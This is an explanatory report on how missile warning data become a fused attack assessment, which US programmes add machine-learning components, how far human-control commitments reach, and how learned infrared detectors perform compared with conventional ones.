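# Machine Learning in Missile Warning: Tracing the Sources of a Fused Attack Assessment

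## How missile warning data becomes an attack assessment

A missile warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that a country uses to detect missile launches and judge whether it is under attack. National leaders receive an attack assessment, which is a judgement of whether a missile attack is under way, how large it is and where the missiles are heading. Computers and officers build it from many reports through sensor fusion, which means combining data from several sensors into one estimate of what is happening.

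Machine learning can enter that process at several points. A machine learning program derives its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by an engineer. It might pick out a rocket plume against a bright background, distinguish one type of missile from another, or match a satellite report and a radar report of the same object. Once the results are combined into a single assessment, a commander may not easily be able to tell which parts came from a learned program. Source attribution is the ability to identify the sensor and processing method behind a judgement, and how much each contributed to the fused result.

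The American warning system is the best documented. Early warning began in the 1950s as a way to spot bomber formations, according to The Star's *Explainer-How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024), and the first systems used very large ground radars. In 1957 the United States and Canada set up the joint command now named the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) to combine the warning data. Satellites that detect the heat of a launch have been in service for more than 50 years, according to the Mitchell Institute (2022), an American research organisation on air and space power.

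The official name of the network is Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment. A handbook chapter, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, divides its work into four steps:

- surveillance, in which sensors on the ground and in space detect and report missile, air and space events
- correlation, in which computers and analysts combine those reports with each other and with intelligence
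- warning, in which officers check what the automated displays show by talking to the sensor sites
- assessment, in which a commander judges how likely it is that an attack is in progress.

### From launch to warning centre

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) fired at the United States from a silo in Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive. Its engines burn for only the first few minutes, and then it coasts. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, gives the fullest public account of what the warning system does in those 30 minutes. Computers have probably shortened some of the processing times since then, but the flight time has not changed, and newer documents describe the same order of steps.

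The first sign of the launch is the heat of the exhaust, which infrared satellites detect while the engines burn. The satellites in service belong to two families, the older Defense Support Program and the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), and the United States is spending nearly $15 billion on their replacements. Within about 30 seconds, the system flags a possible launch. About a minute and a half later, an initial report follows with the probable launch point and the direction of flight.

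That report is the result of earlier processing. The satellites send their data through relay stations to the Mission Control Station, a ground station at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado. There, according to Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a squadron analyses, characterises and validates infrared events before releasing them. If several satellites have detected the same launch, the software tries to merge their reports into one message. Marsh described this automatic merging in 1985. Hayes (2026) finds a similar arrangement in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, a study of a partly redacted 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, in which the ground station fuses the data into event reports. Fusion therefore starts before any radar has detected the missile and before anyone at the warning centre has seen the data.

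Labelling the event a threat or no threat takes another half minute. The missile must then rise above a ground radar's horizon before the radar can detect it. Marsh allowed three to seven minutes for this wait, depending on the radar and the trajectory. Space Operations Command counts seven ground-based radars, including sites in Alaska, California, Greenland, Massachusetts and North Dakota. When a radar detects the missile, its computer forms a track, which is an estimate of one object's position and motion over time, with its uncertainty. The computer uses the track to calculate where the missile came from, where it will land and when.

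The reports come together at the Missile Warning Center in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. Staff from the American armed services and from Canada run the center around the clock, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Missile Warning Center Fact Sheet* (2022). In Marsh's day, several other offices in the mountain helped interpret a detection. The Space Center checked it against more than 4,000 objects in orbit, the Solar Center reported any unusual activity on the sun, and the Intelligence Center added whatever it knew, such as a scheduled test launch.

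Adding up Marsh's intervals gives the following timeline. The second missile in the table is a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) with a 12-minute flight time.

| Step | Time the step takes | Minutes left, ICBM | Minutes left, SLBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite detection and initial report | 2 minutes | 28 | 10 |
| Event labelled threat or no threat | 30 seconds | 27.5 | 9.5 |
| Radar detection | 3 to 7 minutes | 20.5 to 24.5 | 2.5 to 6.5 |
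| NORAD commander's assessment | 30 seconds | 20 to 24 | 2 to 6 |
| President's decision, if a launch order takes 3 minutes to carry out | whatever remains | 17 to 21 | 0 to 3 |

(Marsh's own summary table leaves about three minutes more after radar detection of an ICBM, which does not fit the intervals in the thesis.)

The SLBM column shows that waiting for the second sensor, the radar, can use up most of the warning time. If the submarine fires on a low, flat trajectory, the radar detects the missile even later. Marsh concluded that in some of these cases the system left no time for a decision.

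Other estimates of the president's time differ because they measure from different starting and ending points. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, subtract only the time needed to launch American missiles, two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for SLBMs, and get a maximum of 18 to 28 minutes for warning and decision together. Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer and later a disarmament specialist at Princeton, told The Japan Times (2017) that a president woken at night by news of 100 incoming ICBMs would have at most 10 minutes to decide. Neither estimate leaves much time to ask where a warning came from.

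### What each sensor measures, and what it can mistake for a missile

An infrared satellite measures the heat radiation from a missile's exhaust, so the signal fades once the main engines stop. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, that the system compared each new infrared signature with signatures from earlier Soviet launches. Other things on the ground and in the atmosphere can look similar. The 2011 instruction that Hayes analyses lists aurora, solar glare and interference as background noise, and Hayes adds the afterburners of jet aircraft. The satellites also pick up wildfires and geological activity, which civilian agencies find useful but a missile detector has to reject.

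A radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes. Glare and heat do not affect it in the same way, but an echo from one solid object can look like an echo from another. The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified records, recounts that the new warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon in 1960. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon registered a piece of space debris as a submarine-launched missile. Debris also makes missiles hard to count. Marsh noted that four or five missiles could look like 30.

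Better engineering cannot remove all such errors, because the same setting controls both misses and false reports. If operators make a detector sensitive enough to catch every launch, it will also react to more things that are not launches. According to the 2011 instruction, operators can adjust this balance but cannot eliminate the possibility of a false report. Hart and Goldwater's report states that in 1979 officers held 1,544 routine conferences over sensor indications that turned out to be neither threatening nor ambiguous, or over changes to the sensors. They held another 78 conferences over detections that might have been a threat to North America. In the first half of 1980, they held 2,159 conferences of the first kind and 69 of the second.

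The United States confirms an attack with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, usually infrared satellites and ground radars, an approach called dual phenomenology. Sunlight glinting off a cloud can cause a false detection by an infrared satellite, but it does not produce a radar echo with the speed of a missile. A dead rocket stage falling out of orbit returns a convincing echo, but no satellite will have recorded a matching launch. A single natural cause is unlikely to produce both errors at the same time and in matching places. Designers can therefore keep the satellites sensitive and use the radars to reject false detections. By 1980, Hart and Goldwater wrote, the arrangement had been a basic design feature for many years. It remains one today, and Space Operations Command states that the infrared satellites' outputs "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic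 warning".

One limit of the arrangement is coverage. Strategic Command rates infrared and radar coverage of each threat area separately, as green at 75 per cent or more, yellow from 25 up to 75 per cent, and red below 25 per cent. Full confirmation requires good coverage of the area from both. A newer gap, according to the Mitchell Institute, is that China and Russia are fielding low-flying hypersonic missiles that American ground radars cannot track for at least part of their flight. Radar evidence of such a missile may come late or not at all.

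A more important limit for source attribution is that the two sensors' reports do not stay independent, even though the sensors rely on different physics. A person or program has to decide whether the satellite and radar reports describe the same missile. Marsh gave the example of a satellite and a radar placing one launch in two different locations, so that the display showed two launches. Software can also make the opposite error and join two unrelated reports, which an officer could then mistake for confirmation.

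### Who makes the assessment, and how they check the data

The commander of NORAD assesses attacks on North America. The Department of Defense describes the assessment as combining sensor information with the commander's own judgement of whether that information is valid. Under the handbook, the commander of Strategic Command validates warnings for areas outside North America.

Marsh recorded a scale with two levels, high confidence and low confidence. The commander reported high confidence when the ground stations had confirmation from more than one family of sensors. Newer public documents mention the commander's judgement without giving a scale, so the present wording may be different. In the 1985 version, high confidence meant agreement between kinds of sensor rather than a probability, and it gave no information about how strong each report was or about the software that had turned the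 signals into reports.

Before the commander decides, staff ask the sensor crews by voice whether their data are valid. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, from 1985, describes NORAD's command director contacting the sensor sites at once while the Pentagon opens a conference. Under the current handbook, officers still confirm the automated displays in voice conferences with the sites. If the data lines fail, crews can read the event data over the telephone in a set format.

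Marsh explained that during the call, a NORAD operator asks whether the site's display matches NORAD's. If the site's screen is empty, the operators look for a fault and take the matter no further. If the two screens agree, NORAD treats the event as a threat.

This is a good test for faults in transmission but a weaker one for errors of interpretation. In the sequence Marsh set out, the computer at the sensor site interprets the signals, passes its analysis to the site operator and then generates the message for the command posts. The operator and NORAD are therefore looking at the output of the same computer, and if it has mistaken glare for a plume, both screens will show a missile. Marsh stressed that trained people observe every step, and that an operator who has little confidence in what the computer reports can declare a false alarm. But knowing when to do so depends on experience of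 how the program tends to go wrong, and the operator has less of that experience to draw on if the program's behaviour changes with each retraining.

The decision then moves up through a series of conferences. In the system of the 1980s there were three:

- A missile display conference brought together duty officers at four command posts: NORAD, Strategic Air Command (which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles), the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its alternate in Maryland. Any of the four could call one.
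- A threat assessment conference added senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They could order protective steps, for example preparing bombers for take-off. Officers convened four of these between January 1979 and June 1980.
- A missile attack conference brought in the president. As of 1985 nobody had ever convened one.

The 2011 instruction uses different names, the National Event Conference and the National Threat Conference, but the process ends the same way. The president, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs learn over an emergency conference line whether an attack on North America, or on American assets or allies, is occurring.

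Each conference involves more senior people than the last, and they are further from the sensors. The crew at a radar site works with tracks and signal strengths, the duty officers work with displays of missile counts and impact points, and the president hears a judgement. Some detail has to be left out at each stage, since nobody could brief a president on signal strengths in ten minutes, but the details that identify a method are among the first to go.

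### Russia and China

Far less is public about the other large nuclear powers. Russia also uses ground radars, which Postol (2022) describes as serving both early warning and missile defence. His slides sketch an attack in which a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere ionises the air at 60 to 80 kilometres, and the ionised layer absorbs the radar signal and blinds the radar. Russia would then lose one of its two possible kinds of evidence when it needed both. There is no public account of China's procedures, confidence levels or conferences comparable to the American documents. Outsiders can therefore say little about source attribution in either country, and Hayes ends his study hoping that other nuclear states will begin to release their own documents.

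### Three questions about a source

Source attribution for a warning has to identify which sensor reported, which method interpreted the data, and how much the result depended on each.

*Example – a confirmed launch on a display*

A duty officer sees an alert for one missile heading for the west coast. The display lists two sources beside the alert, an infrared satellite and a ground radar, and marks both as confirmed.

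The officer knows which sensors reported but not which method generated the satellite report. A fixed brightness threshold, a comparison with stored signatures and a program trained on past launches would all produce the same entry on the screen.

The officer also does not know how much each source mattered. The radar track may have been strong enough to justify a warning on its own, or the radar return may have been faint and the software accepted it as a missile only because a satellite report had arrived a few minutes earlier. In the second case, the software has in effect counted the satellite report twice. To find out, someone would have to rerun the calculation without the satellite report and see whether it still produced a warning.

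Identifying the sensor as an infrared satellite does not identify the method used to process its data, because one set of satellites can feed several methods. SBIRS data goes to both the strategic warning network and a separate network for forces in the field. Hayes shows that the two work to different standards. Strategic warning must be unambiguous, but theatre commanders, who may have only minutes before a short-range missile lands, have chosen to accept more false reports in order to get reports faster. According to Space Operations Command, a second squadron at Buckley applies experimental techniques to infrared data to detect new kinds of threat.

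The older American system offered a partial check on method. Data from the satellites and from the Pave Paws radars, which covered submarine launches, went directly to all four command posts. NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis of the same data. Duty officers there could compare two separate computations on two displays, and a disagreement between them pointed to a fault in the processing, not the sensor. In June 1980 this helped officers to recognise false missile counts within minutes. Data from other radars reached those three posts only through NORAD, so the check did not cover it. The check also worked only where the two computations were different, because two copies of one program will make the same mistake.

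Machine learning makes the second question harder to answer. A learned component is a processing step whose behaviour was fitted to training data instead of being written out as rules or physical equations. Suppose an engineer wants a program to separate rocket plumes from sunlight on clouds. The engineer could write a rule that reports a launch if a spot stays above a certain brightness for three scans in a row and moves faster than a certain speed. Anyone can read that rule, dispute it and check how a false report met its conditions. Alternatively, the engineer could collect several thousand recordings, label each one "plume" or "cloud", and let a training program adjust a large set of numbers until the outputs match the labels. The trained program may well be more accurate, but its numbers do not correspond to conditions such as "bright for three scans", so the engineer cannot tell from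 reading them why it reported a launch on a particular morning.

The line between hand-written and learned programs is not always sharp. The signature comparison that Hart and Goldwater described in 1980 used a library of past launches, so its behaviour depended on data, even if engineers had written the comparison by hand. A program that sets only its brightness threshold from past recordings is also, strictly speaking, partly learned, but it is still easy to inspect because the threshold is a single number with a clear meaning.

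Hand-written software can be opaque too. According to *Missile Warning Center*, an encyclopedia article, one software centre at Cheyenne Mountain maintained 26 command systems, with 12 million lines of code in 24 programming languages. No duty officer could follow a warning through all that code in the time available, and probably no single engineer could either. With enough time, though, a team can trace a hand-written program's output back to particular lines and ask what those lines were for. For a learned component, the team can examine the training data, test the program on new recordings and measure how its output changes when the input changes. These methods can reveal a good deal about the program's behaviour, but they take preparation, and nobody can start them during a 12-minute missile flight.

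## What governments have disclosed and promised about AI in warning systems

At least one US missile warning system in service uses machine learning, according to the company that built its software. The United States is developing or seeking several others. Most of the detailed public record is American, because the United States publishes contracts, audits and budget requests for its warning programmes. Russia and China disclose far less, and outsiders know their positions on AI mainly from joint statements and votes at the United Nations.

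Several governments have also promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Such a promise may cover only the decision to launch, or it may also cover the evidence a leader relies on. A learned component in a warning system affects that evidence, so a promise about the launch decision alone does not limit the component's use.

The table lists the main American programmes. "Fielded" means that crews use the system in operations.

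| Programme | Status | Public evidence of a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE, a new ground system for warning satellites | Fielded with one squadron since September 2025, due to reach the main strategic warning squadron by early 2027 | The contractor's announcement mentions AI, the official one does not |
| False-track filter for the SBIRS satellites | Tested, with service planned for early 2025 | Official description of a machine learning program |
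| Software from the Tools, Applications and Processing Laboratory | Contracted and in development | Contract notices and a budget summary |
| Tracking Layer satellites in low orbit | Contracted, with demonstration satellites launched | A roadmap lists automatic target recognition without naming a method |
| Golden Dome missile defence | Funded | None in the budget totals |
| Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Proposed, with bids due in September 2026 | The call for bids asks for AI |

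### FORGE

FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution) is the Space Force's new ground system for missile warning satellites. It takes in infrared data from SBIRS and the older Defense Support Program satellites, and it will later process data from their replacements. On 23 September 2025 the Space Force accepted a version of FORGE for operational use. This version has new data-processing software from SciTec, a defence contractor, and went to the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley Space Force Base.

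SciTec (2025) announced that the software has "AI/ML throughout the stack", meaning at every level of processing. The company said that this, along with new image processing and signal detection, dramatically increased sensitivity, so crews can detect fainter threats sooner and follow them for longer. Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's satellites and ground systems, announced the same delivery without mentioning AI. The announcements are compatible, but the evidence of a learned component comes from the company that sells the software. SciTec also did not specify which steps use machine learning, which matters because a learned program that picks out faint plumes would directly affect warnings, while one that sorts archived images would have almost no effect on them.

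A different unit, the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, has the main round-the-clock warning mission. Sodders writes in *Sense, Make Sense, Win* that FORGE will support that squadron by early 2027. The 11th Squadron's work is still relevant to warning, because its director of operations told Space Systems Command that FORGE lets the squadron's operators send better messages for missile warning, missile defence and intelligence.

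FORGE may also change where satellite and radar data are first combined, which in the older arrangement is Cheyenne Mountain. Colonel Stevie Medeiros, a senior manager of the programme, told Sodders that FORGE could correlate a SBIRS detection with information from ground radars. Lieutenant Colonel Dan Groller, who also manages FORGE, gave the Upgraded Early Warning Radars as an example of a future source. Neither officer described using machine learning for this matching. But if FORGE does the matching, one software system will handle both kinds of evidence on which dual phenomenology depends, and a fault in it could affect both.

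The software will also keep changing. Groller said that "by design we should never be done", and in October 2025 SciTec announced that it expected to deliver four more major operational milestones within two years. Anyone trying to identify the method behind a warning will therefore need to know which version was running at the time.

### A filter for false tracks

The Space Force has disclosed much more about a smaller project, a learned filter that removes false tracks before operators see them. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) explains that the filter was needed because crews were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, or about nine an hour, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The filter examines dozens of features of each track, such as speed and altitude, and classifies it as real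 or false. In a proof-of-concept study with more than 100,000 tracks, it could remove 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding a real one.

On those figures, the crews' load would fall from about nine events an hour to about two. However, the announcement omits the number of real launches in the study, which determines how strongly the result supports the filter's safety. If real launches were as rare in the study as in the crews' monthly workload, the 100,000 tracks included only about 80. A filter that wrongly discarded 3.5 per cent of real launches would still have roughly one chance in twenty of keeping all 80. The developers may well have used a larger share of real launches, which would make the result stronger.

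The project had a budget of $5.4 million, and the Space Force planned to accept the filter for operations between January and March 2025. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, reports that Northrop Grumman is the developer and that the software would run at the SBIRS ground stations, also starting in 2025. Both accounts describe a plan, not its completion. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), a November 2026 article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, still describes what the software could do if it succeeded. The safest description of the filter is that it has been tested and scheduled for operation.

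Source attribution is difficult with a filter, because a filter mainly affects what operators do not see. An officer who doubts an alert can ask which program produced it, but if the filter discards a real track, no alert appears and the officer has no reason to ask.

### Software still in development

The Space Force develops further infrared software at its Tools, Applications and Processing (TAP) Laboratory. Payload's *Space Force Turns to TAP Labs To Bridge Tech Gaps* describes this lab and a sister lab for tracking objects in space as government-run incubators. The labs exist because launch alert data is too secret to give to a start-up's programmers, so the companies work inside a government programme.

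Machine learning has been part of the lab's work since its early days. Monch's *USAF Looks to Improving Automated Target Recognition* reports a contract with Decisive Analytics for machine learning that would detect targets and identify their type in real time. According to SpaceNews, Outside Analytics later won $25 million for work at the lab to integrate data from missile warning satellites and other sensors. G2Xchange, which tracks government contracts, lists an Air Force award to speed up the use of AI on data from the large constellations of infrared satellites now in preparation.

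The Space Force wants automation and machine learning to reduce the mental load on operators as it fuses data from old and new satellites, according to HigherGov's *Next Generation OPIR*, a summary of the service's 2026 budget request for new infrared satellites and related work. These contracts and budget plans do not show that a program has reached a warning crew. Payload describes the 2nd Space Warning Squadron as a potential customer for the labs' software.

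### Satellites in low orbit and Golden Dome

Much of the new data will come from the Tracking Layer, a constellation of infrared satellites that the Space Development Agency is building in low orbit. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, explains how the agency plans to process the data:

- A computer on each satellite searches the infrared images for possible missiles.
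- The computer forms a two-dimensional track with the object's position, brightness and motion across the field of view.
- The satellite sends the track to the ground in a standard message format.
- Ground software combines tracks from satellites that see the same object from different angles, which gives a three-dimensional track.

GAO's account of these steps does not mention machine learning, and engineers could write programs for all of them by hand. A Space Development Agency roadmap (2024) lists automatic target recognition on board the satellites and three-dimensional fusion in space instead of on the ground. Target recognition often uses machine learning, but the roadmap entry does not name a method. If the agency puts a learned program on the satellites, the ground stations might receive messages in the same format as before, with no sign that the method had changed.

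The satellites come from several companies, including L3Harris, Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and Sierra Space, and each company supplies its own ground system to relay the tracks. A single fused track could therefore depend on detection programs from two or three manufacturers.

The agency began launching demonstration satellites for the Tracking Layer in April 2023 and expects full capability only with a group of satellites whose launches start in 2029. GAO found that the agency had overestimated how mature some of its technology was and had cut back a planned demonstration. GAO also interviewed three of the military commands that will rely on the data, including Strategic Command, and reported that the commands have too little insight into how the agency sets its requirements. That makes it harder for them to insist on a record of how each satellite processed its data.

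Systems used for strategic warning may face a stricter test. *Space Sensing Update* (Davis, 2023), a set of slides by the officer then in charge of the Space Force's sensing programmes, includes work on how to certify large constellations for the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment network. Certification would be a natural point to require a list of learned components. In the same slides, Davis asks industry for algorithms to fuse tracks from several orbits and for automation to detect new threats against cluttered backgrounds.

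Golden Dome, the Trump administration's missile defence initiative, depends on the same sensors. Breaking Defense's *Space Force programs supporting Golden Dome see big FY27 budget boost* (2026) reports large increases for missile warning and tracking, and for a network to carry sensor data to the forces that would fire at a target. Budget tables from the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, show $17.5 billion for the Golden Dome fund in fiscal year 2027, down from $21.1 billion in 2026. The Space Force's total research and development budget would roughly double, from $20.3 billion to $40.7 billion. Those totals do not show how much will go to machine learning.

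### A call for bids that asks for provenance

The newest American project also has the most explicit requirements for source attribution. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, was seeking AI software to fuse data on space and missile threats. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reported the call two weeks before bids closed on 24 September. The project is still a proposal.

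In its call for proposals, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, DIU asks for software that combines radar and sensor feeds, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports. The software's outputs must have "transparent reasoning, confidence scoring, and data provenance". Bidders must also supply documents that let the government evaluate the algorithms and the training data. A system that met these terms would identify the sensors behind a result and should give some account of the method. DIU does not ask for a measure of how much each input changed the result.

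Other requirements in the same call leave people less time to use that information. The software must display new data within five seconds of its arrival, and preferably within two. It must send results to human operators and directly to other machines, where they can drive automated command-and-control processes. DIU wants alerts that work whether an analyst takes part in each step, a person only supervises, or the process is fully automated. Provenance data would be of little use to a commander in the fully automated case unless somebody examined it afterwards.

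### The case for AI in warning

Supporters of AI in warning systems first cite the amount of data. Groller told Sodders that the old ground system was not meant to process everything that operators now receive, and the new constellations will add far more. Davis said the problem was that detections were increasing while the number of operators was limited. Anita McCorvey, the official who proposed the false-track filter, told Sodders that she wanted to minimise what operators have to read and evaluate, "so that all they have to do is make the final decision".

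They also argue that software can save time. McCorvey said the data has to be processed "in the blink of an eye" to be worth anything. Faster software could shorten the two and a half minutes of satellite processing that come first in Marsh's timeline, and for a submarine-launched missile even one extra minute would be valuable. But it cannot shorten the longest delay, which is the wait for a missile to rise above a radar's horizon.

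Hypersonic missiles are a different reason to consider machine learning. They can glide and manoeuvre, and according to Sodders they appear dimmer on radar. The older satellites may see the boost phase and then lose the missile until it reappears. Satellites in lower orbits should be able to follow it for longer, but GAO points out that a fast-moving satellite has more trouble separating a target from the background. These satellites therefore need better software. That software need not use machine learning, although a program that can fit itself to complicated backgrounds is obviously attractive.

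The argument that AI would improve accuracy bears most directly on accidental war. Agahi suggests that AI could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, and could detect unusual sensor readings that point to a fault. Technical failures have caused several false alarms, so a program that recognised a failing sensor would address a known danger. Signature comparison is an old idea, but machine learning would do it better, and the false-track study is the most specific public evidence that it can.

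### The case against it

Agahi also sets out the objections. A program may detect a launch correctly but not help determine whether it is an attack, because that depends on the political and military situation. An AI-generated assessment could influence a decision while leaving out important information or uncertainty. Officers might also rely on the system too much.

The current American procedure partly answers the objection about context, since officers at several command posts discuss each serious event and the commander of NORAD adds a personal judgement. It does less to prevent over-reliance. McCorvey's aim of leaving operators only the final decision is close to what the critics fear, because people who no longer review false tracks get less practice telling them from real ones. Supporters can reply that a crew with nine events an hour, nearly all of them false, may not be examining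 each one carefully either. The two sides disagree about how well crews judge with and without the filter, which experiments could measure.

Agahi draws a further warning from the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, in which the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets. On 28 February a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi cites it as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence. The strike alone does not establish how far AI was responsible, and choosing targets differs from judging an incoming attack, but officers in a missile warning centre would have much less time to check the intelligence behind an assessment.

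There is also disagreement about how urgent this is. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged in June that at the Pentagon, AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" to AI in planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They cited cybersecurity for nuclear command systems as an example of continuing progress. Their judgment is compatible with what SciTec reports about FORGE, because warning satellites also serve missile defence and forces in the field. A learned component can therefore enter strategic warning through an ordinary upgrade to the satellites' ground system, without anyone treating it as a nuclear AI project.

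### What the human-control commitments cover

On 16 November 2024 China and the United States, under Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp call the agreement a valuable first step and note that the United States had already made its own commitment to human control.

The wording covers the decision but not the evidence behind it. Suppose a learned program detects a launch, another program matches the detection to a radar track, and the president hears that the warning has high confidence. If the president alone then decides whether to respond, the process is consistent with both governments' statements, even if nobody in the chain of command knew that either program was used.

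France and the United Kingdom have gone further, with a long-standing policy of keeping "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The preamble to the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the resolution on AI and nuclear command adopted on 1 December 2025, quotes this policy. Because the promise covers informing decisions as well as executing them, it is hard to exclude the production of an attack assessment, which informs a leader's decision.

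The extent of the promise is less clear. A government could argue that filtering out false tracks is a routine step, not a critical action. It could also argue that an officer's approval of a finished warning is enough human involvement, even if the officer cannot tell which programs produced it. So the policy covers warning evidence but includes no commitment to identify the sources of that evidence.

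In its resolution, the UN General Assembly demands that humans keep control and oversight of the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons", including those that use AI. The resolution does not define these systems or mention early warning. The American handbook describes the warning network in its chapter on nuclear command, control and communications. By that usage, the demand would cover the network, but a state with a narrower definition could exclude its satellites and radars.

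The preamble supports the broader reading because the Assembly expresses concern there about "induced distortions in decision-making environments", shorter response times, and misleading outputs from AI systems, all of which could arise from a faulty warning. A later paragraph, which is more specific about launch, urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which AI systems remain subject to human control and do not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to put those policies into practice and, where national security allows, to voluntarily tell other states how they do so. A government could use such a report to disclose learned components in its warning system, but the resolution does not specifically ask for that.

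The resolution has little support among the states it most concerns. The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the draft on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly then voted 118 to 9 in favor, again with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Six of the nine states that voted against it have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea. China did not vote against it. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

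These six governments voted against the only one of the three texts that asks for published policies and some account of how they work in practice. A vote against it does not amount to support for automated launch, as the American statement with China and the Franco-British policy show.

The Assembly put the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026. In November the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argued that human launch authority will be meaningful only if cooperative security agreements turn the political principle into operational safeguards. For missile warning, one such safeguard would be a rule that every attack assessment identify the learned components that contributed to it. The American-Chinese, Franco-British and UN wordings do not include such a rule.

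## Machine learning in detecting and classifying launches

Before a ground station sends a satellite or radar report, several programs process the raw measurements to estimate where an object is, how it is moving and perhaps what it is. Each program discards some of the information it receives. Engineers can write most of these programs by hand or train them from examples. Researchers have published trained versions of the main steps, tested mostly on aircraft, ships and simulated missiles.

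### Finding a launch in infrared images

An infrared image is a grid of pixels that record brightness, and a distant target may cover only a few of them. Researchers call the task of finding such targets infrared small target detection, where "small" usually means less than 9 by 9 pixels. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues, 2026) surveys 1,035 papers on the task and lists SBIRS among its applications. About 64 per cent of the methods reviewed use deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers.

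Processing starts by removing the background. A conventional program estimates what each pixel would look like without a target, using the neighbouring pixels in a window of between 3 by 3 and 15 by 15, and subtracts the estimate. Clouds and sea mostly change gradually from one pixel to the next, so they nearly cancel out, while a small hot spot remains. Another family of methods treats the whole image as the sum of a repetitive background and a few isolated bright exceptions, and searches for the split that fits best. Neither approach needs training examples, and both discard the background and pass on an image of what is left. A known weakness of both is that cloud edges also differ sharply from their surroundings. Bouwmans and colleagues note that filters often amplify such edges and cause false alarms.

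The program then decides which of the remaining spots are bright enough to report. Under the Neyman–Pearson criterion, the engineer sets an acceptable probability of a false alarm and chooses the test that detects the most real targets at that level. Even a strict setting of one in a million per pixel will produce about one false detection per frame in a million-pixel image. Programs therefore look for spots that persist and move plausibly over several frames. They pass on the position, time and brightness of each spot and discard anything below the threshold, which may include the first faint signs of a real plume.

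A learned detector usually removes the background and finds the target in a single step. Developers train it on a large set of images in which they have marked the target pixels, and it produces a map that labels each pixel as target or background. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understand Before Detect* that such a map reduces clouds, coasts and cities to "background" and loses any information about how the target relates to its surroundings. An officer who wants to know whether a spot lay on the edge of a sunlit cloud would have to go back to the original image. With the conventional method, an engineer could at least inspect the image that remained after the background was removed, to which the threshold was applied.

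Wildfire detection is a close civilian parallel to launch detection, because both use similar infrared wavelengths and have to reject some of the same false signals. According to *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026), operational systems look for spots hotter than their surroundings, then apply hand-written rules to reject sun glint and hot surfaces. The paper proposes a neural network of less than one megabyte that could detect fires on board a satellite.

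### Testing detectors on unfamiliar images

Most published studies train and test a detector on images from the same collection, which makes the task easier. In *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test using three public datasets with 2,754 images in total. They trained each learned detector on two datasets and tested it on the third. They also tested conventional detectors, which needed no training.

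The table shows four of the detectors. Each cell gives the share of targets found, then the average number of pixels wrongly marked as targets per 256-by-256-pixel image, calculated from the published false-alarm rates. S²CP-MSHNet is the researchers' own modification of MSHNet, meant to handle unfamiliar images better.

| Detector | NUAA-SIRST | NUDT-SIRST | IRSTD-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-hat filter (conventional) | 90.7%, 12.7 pixels | 69.4%, 5.0 pixels | 69.7%, 40.7 pixels |
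| LIG (conventional) | 88.9%, 5.1 pixels | 78.4%, 11.2 pixels | 81.1%, 40.9 pixels |
| MSHNet (learned) | 95.4%, 1.0 pixels | 78.4%, 2.5 pixels | 86.7%, 7.3 pixels |
| S²CP-MSHNet (learned) | 97.2%, 0.2 pixels | 82.5%, 2.1 pixels | 90.5%, 2.7 pixels |

The main advantage of the learned detectors here is fewer false alarms. On NUDT-SIRST, MSHNet and the conventional LIG found the same share of targets, but LIG wrongly marked more than four times as many pixels. Some other differences are small. The detection rates on NUAA-SIRST are consistent with a test set of about 109 targets, so the gap between the two learned detectors is two targets.

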